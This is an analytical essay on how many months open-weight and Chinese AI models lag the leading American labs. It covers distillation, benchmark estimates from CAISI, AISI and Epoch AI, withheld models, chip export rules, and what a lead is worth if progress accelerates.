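Distilling a leading model, which means training another model on its outputs, doesn't take much data. Epoch AI says that about 4 billion tokens are enough for DeepSeek-R1, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. The results depend on the size of the model being trained. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME mathematics competition. After training on R1's outputs, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%.

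Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but less than tenfold. The estimate is rough because the reduction varied widely between tests, from severalfold on a set of hard science questions to more than a hundredfold on one mathematics benchmark. Distillation also mainly helps a company get close to the model it is copying, and the company needs its own methods or data to overtake that model.

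Labs have started to block distillation. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of its flagship model, GLM-5.5. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation.

A lab can also withhold particular abilities from rivals. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggests this is because Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacking computers, so a collection of Claude's answers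 would contain few good examples for Kimi to learn from. This is plausible, but nobody outside Moonshot knows what the company trained on.

### From o1-preview to its first equals

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, DeepSeek announced an early version of R1 and said it matched o1-preview on two mathematics tests. The full R1 followed in January 2025, four months after o1-preview. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much training compute as o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative.

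Cloutier and colleagues applied a tougher standard, combining several benchmarks then used to judge reasoning models. R1 scored 12.1 points below OpenAI's first reasoning model. DeepSeek closed that gap with an updated R1 on 28 May 2025, which makes OpenAI's lead eight and a half months, compared with ten weeks or four months on the other tests. By then OpenAI had released a stronger model, o3, so DeepSeek was still behind.

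Cloutier and colleagues think rivals are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and find that, with each new era, open models took about half as long to match the era's first leading closed model. In the latest era, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. The trend is weak because it rests on only three cases, and the last depends on which closed model they start from. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own tests, and an open model took six months to pass it.

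### How far behind open and Chinese models are

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, so estimates of how far open models and Chinese models trail the leaders largely cover the same models.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) measured the gap using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January to late May 2026, they took the best open model available and found the latest date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. The average gap was four months. This test allows for a lot of uncertainty, because an open model counts as level if it scores higher in as few as 5% of resampled versions of the data. When they required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the gap grew to six months.

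How far behind Kimi K2.6 was depends on the standard used. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, so on the stricter test Kimi was at least five months behind at release. But the plausible range for each score is about ten points wide, so the two models might have been equally capable.

CAISI uses a method from school testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits both to the results so that

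chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. It rates models' abilities on an Elo scale, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

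In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put that model level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at hacking and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results, one on hacking and one on understanding photographs of half-built IKEA furniture:

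| Estimate | Follower | Ability tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | Best open models | Overall | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models | Furniture assembly | 7 |
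| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

These figures fit fairly well with the average lag since 2023 given in Epoch AI's *Chinese AI models have lagged the US frontier by 7 months*.

Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, because developers can train on problems that closely resemble the tests, whether or not they mean to cheat. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro matched models about two months old. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some of its questions were not public. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* found that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

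CAISI's numbers have weaknesses too. CAISI turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure the models' maximum abilities, so the scores overstate the hacking ability customers get. It also belongs to a government competing with China, although AISI's independent tests of hacking gave similar results.

All these estimates measure the age of the leading model that a follower has now matched, but a lead is the time the follower will need to match today's best model. The two are equal only if the gap stays constant. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another combined index, level with a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. The 3.4-month figure does not show how long Z.ai would need to gain the other nine points.

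### Two labs at the top

A lab that is far ahead of everyone must be far ahead of its closest rival, and the leading American labs are each other's closest rivals. In Epoch AI's data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6 in February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 156.1 in March and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2 in April. These differences are much smaller than the uncertainty in any one score. GPT-5.5 then reached 158.2, also in April. None of the three companies had a clear lead among released models that spring.

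More than one company also made a much faster gain later in the year. ARC-AGI-3 is a test of small, game-like environments without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation presented it in *ARC-AGI-3* in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard set-up and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3%, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

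Scores on a well-known test rose from almost nothing to more than 70% in eight months, and two companies had reached that level by the end of that time. This is a small example of rapid progress that didn't stay with one lab. It doesn't show whether the gain spread from one company to the other, because both had reason to work on the test and may have found different solutions. One of them could also have been months ahead internally.

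In another run, which ARC Prize verified, Astra scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. That is 30 points more than it scored with the standard set-up, which shows how much the software around a model can add. Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up, higher than Astra did, so the 100% score doesn't put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

### Models that labs keep back

Public comparisons date a model from its release, but its developer can start using it when training ends. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. The gap between release dates equals the real lag only if the leader and follower wait equally long before release. If the leader waits seven months and the follower waits one, the real lag is six months longer than that gap. Edwards and Emberson accept that their four-month figure is probably too low for this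 reason.

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best recent example. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI later named as one of two models that in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since AISI began testing. Cloutier and colleagues assume that training ended in mid-February and count 114 days from then to the release of Fable 5, which they treat as the end of the delay. That count puts the release in the second week of June. If their guess about the starting date is right, Anthropic and its chosen partners had the model to themselves for nearly four months.

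OpenAI matched most of Mythos Preview's abilities within weeks, before the four-month restriction ended. It released GPT-5.5, the other model AISI singled out, on 23 April. CAISI later ran both models on nine tests, and GPT-5.5 was ahead or no more than about four points behind on seven of them. Mythos Preview kept a clear lead on the other two, which were ordinary software repair (90% to 81%) and building working attacks from known flaws (57% to 41%), the ability that worried governments most.

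Open models took longer. In July, AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag couldn't be used to predict whether open models would repeat the spring's jumps. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it performed about as well as Anthropic's June model on three simulated computer networks, a lag of four months. Neither model completed the hardest network.

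This result also limits how much a lab can expect to gain by withholding an ability. Kimi K3 was well behind on hacking in July, perhaps because Anthropic's filters kept useful examples out of its training data. Three months later, its successor had caught up with Mythos 5. Either enough examples got through, or Moonshot taught the model these skills without them.

AISI adds that Mythos 5 isn't Anthropic's most capable model. A take-off driven by automated research would depend on the system Anthropic uses only internally, and nobody outside the company can measure how far Moonshot is behind that system.

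### What chip controls do to followers

Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite having far less hardware. Some of them rent American chips in other countries, because US export controls limit what they can import.

A new US rule makes that harder. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also requires licences to send such chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for many American companies.

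Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects this to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. The same report says the rule could push Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 into 2027. Unnamed people made both forecasts within days of the rule taking effect, and Moonshot's is for a complete cut-off that may not happen. Companies may also adapt. Z.ai released the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 the same week and says a new design lets it perform like models three or four times its size.

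Suppose a company's new models are four months behind the leader's when released, and the leader improves steadily. If the company releases a model every six months, its best one is ten months behind just before the next release, and seven months behind on average. If it releases one every year, those figures rise to 16 and 10 months. Such a slowdown would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. With less compute, the new models would probably be weaker too.

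This could widen the gap between the United States and China, but it does little to help a small American team get ahead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the rivals most able to copy that team, can still buy chips.

### What four months are worth

If followers have trailed by four to eight months for several years, their position looks stable. The same lead is worth more when progress is faster. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold a year. After four months, the leader's advantage is

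10^(4/12) ≈ 2.2

A rival could make up for that with a little more than twice as many chips. If progress doubled in speed, roughly the acceleration METR estimated at Anthropic, the factor would be 4.6. If it became ten times as fast, the same four months would give

10^(10 × 4/12) ≈ 2,150

No rival could close that gap by spending more. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that each doubling of effective compute adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a factor of 2.2 would add about 5 points and a factor of 2,150 about 50. GPT-5.5 scored only 32 points more than the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released three years earlier. The relationship may not hold over such a wide range, but it gives some idea of the size of the gap.

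Christiano would reply that rivals speed up too. If AI makes research ten times as fast in every lab, it should also make copying ten times as fast, and a four-month lead would shrink to about 12 days. Twelve days of progress at the faster pace would amount to a factor of about 2.2, the same as four months at the old pace. As long as catching up speeds up as much as progress does, acceleration gives the leader no extra advantage.

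That reply is right if every strong lab has similar AI researchers and enough chips to run them, but it is weaker if some part of catching up can't be shortened. Epoch AI notes that a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would still have to train a model with it, which might take three months. At ten times today's assumed pace, three months of progress amounts to a factor of about 320. But training runs of that length would slow the leader down too. The rival is at a disadvantage only if its own runs take longer, most likely because it has fewer chips.

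The reply fails altogether if only the leader speeds up. A lab that uses its best AI only for its own research gives rivals nothing to distil, no paper to read and no proof that the method works. They can still learn from former employees, steal the model or discover the method themselves, but any of these might take months.

Suppose a leader is four months ahead of its rival, and both are increasing their effective compute tenfold a year. The leader then starts improving ten times as fast, while the rival continues at the old pace. Six months later, the leader has about 68,000 times as much effective compute as the rival, which would need nearly five years at its own pace to reach the leader's current level. Yet the rival's lag is usually measured by how long ago the leader had a system as good as the rival's current one. By that measure, the lag has grown only from four months to 5.8, and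 even this assumes that the leader's models are public.
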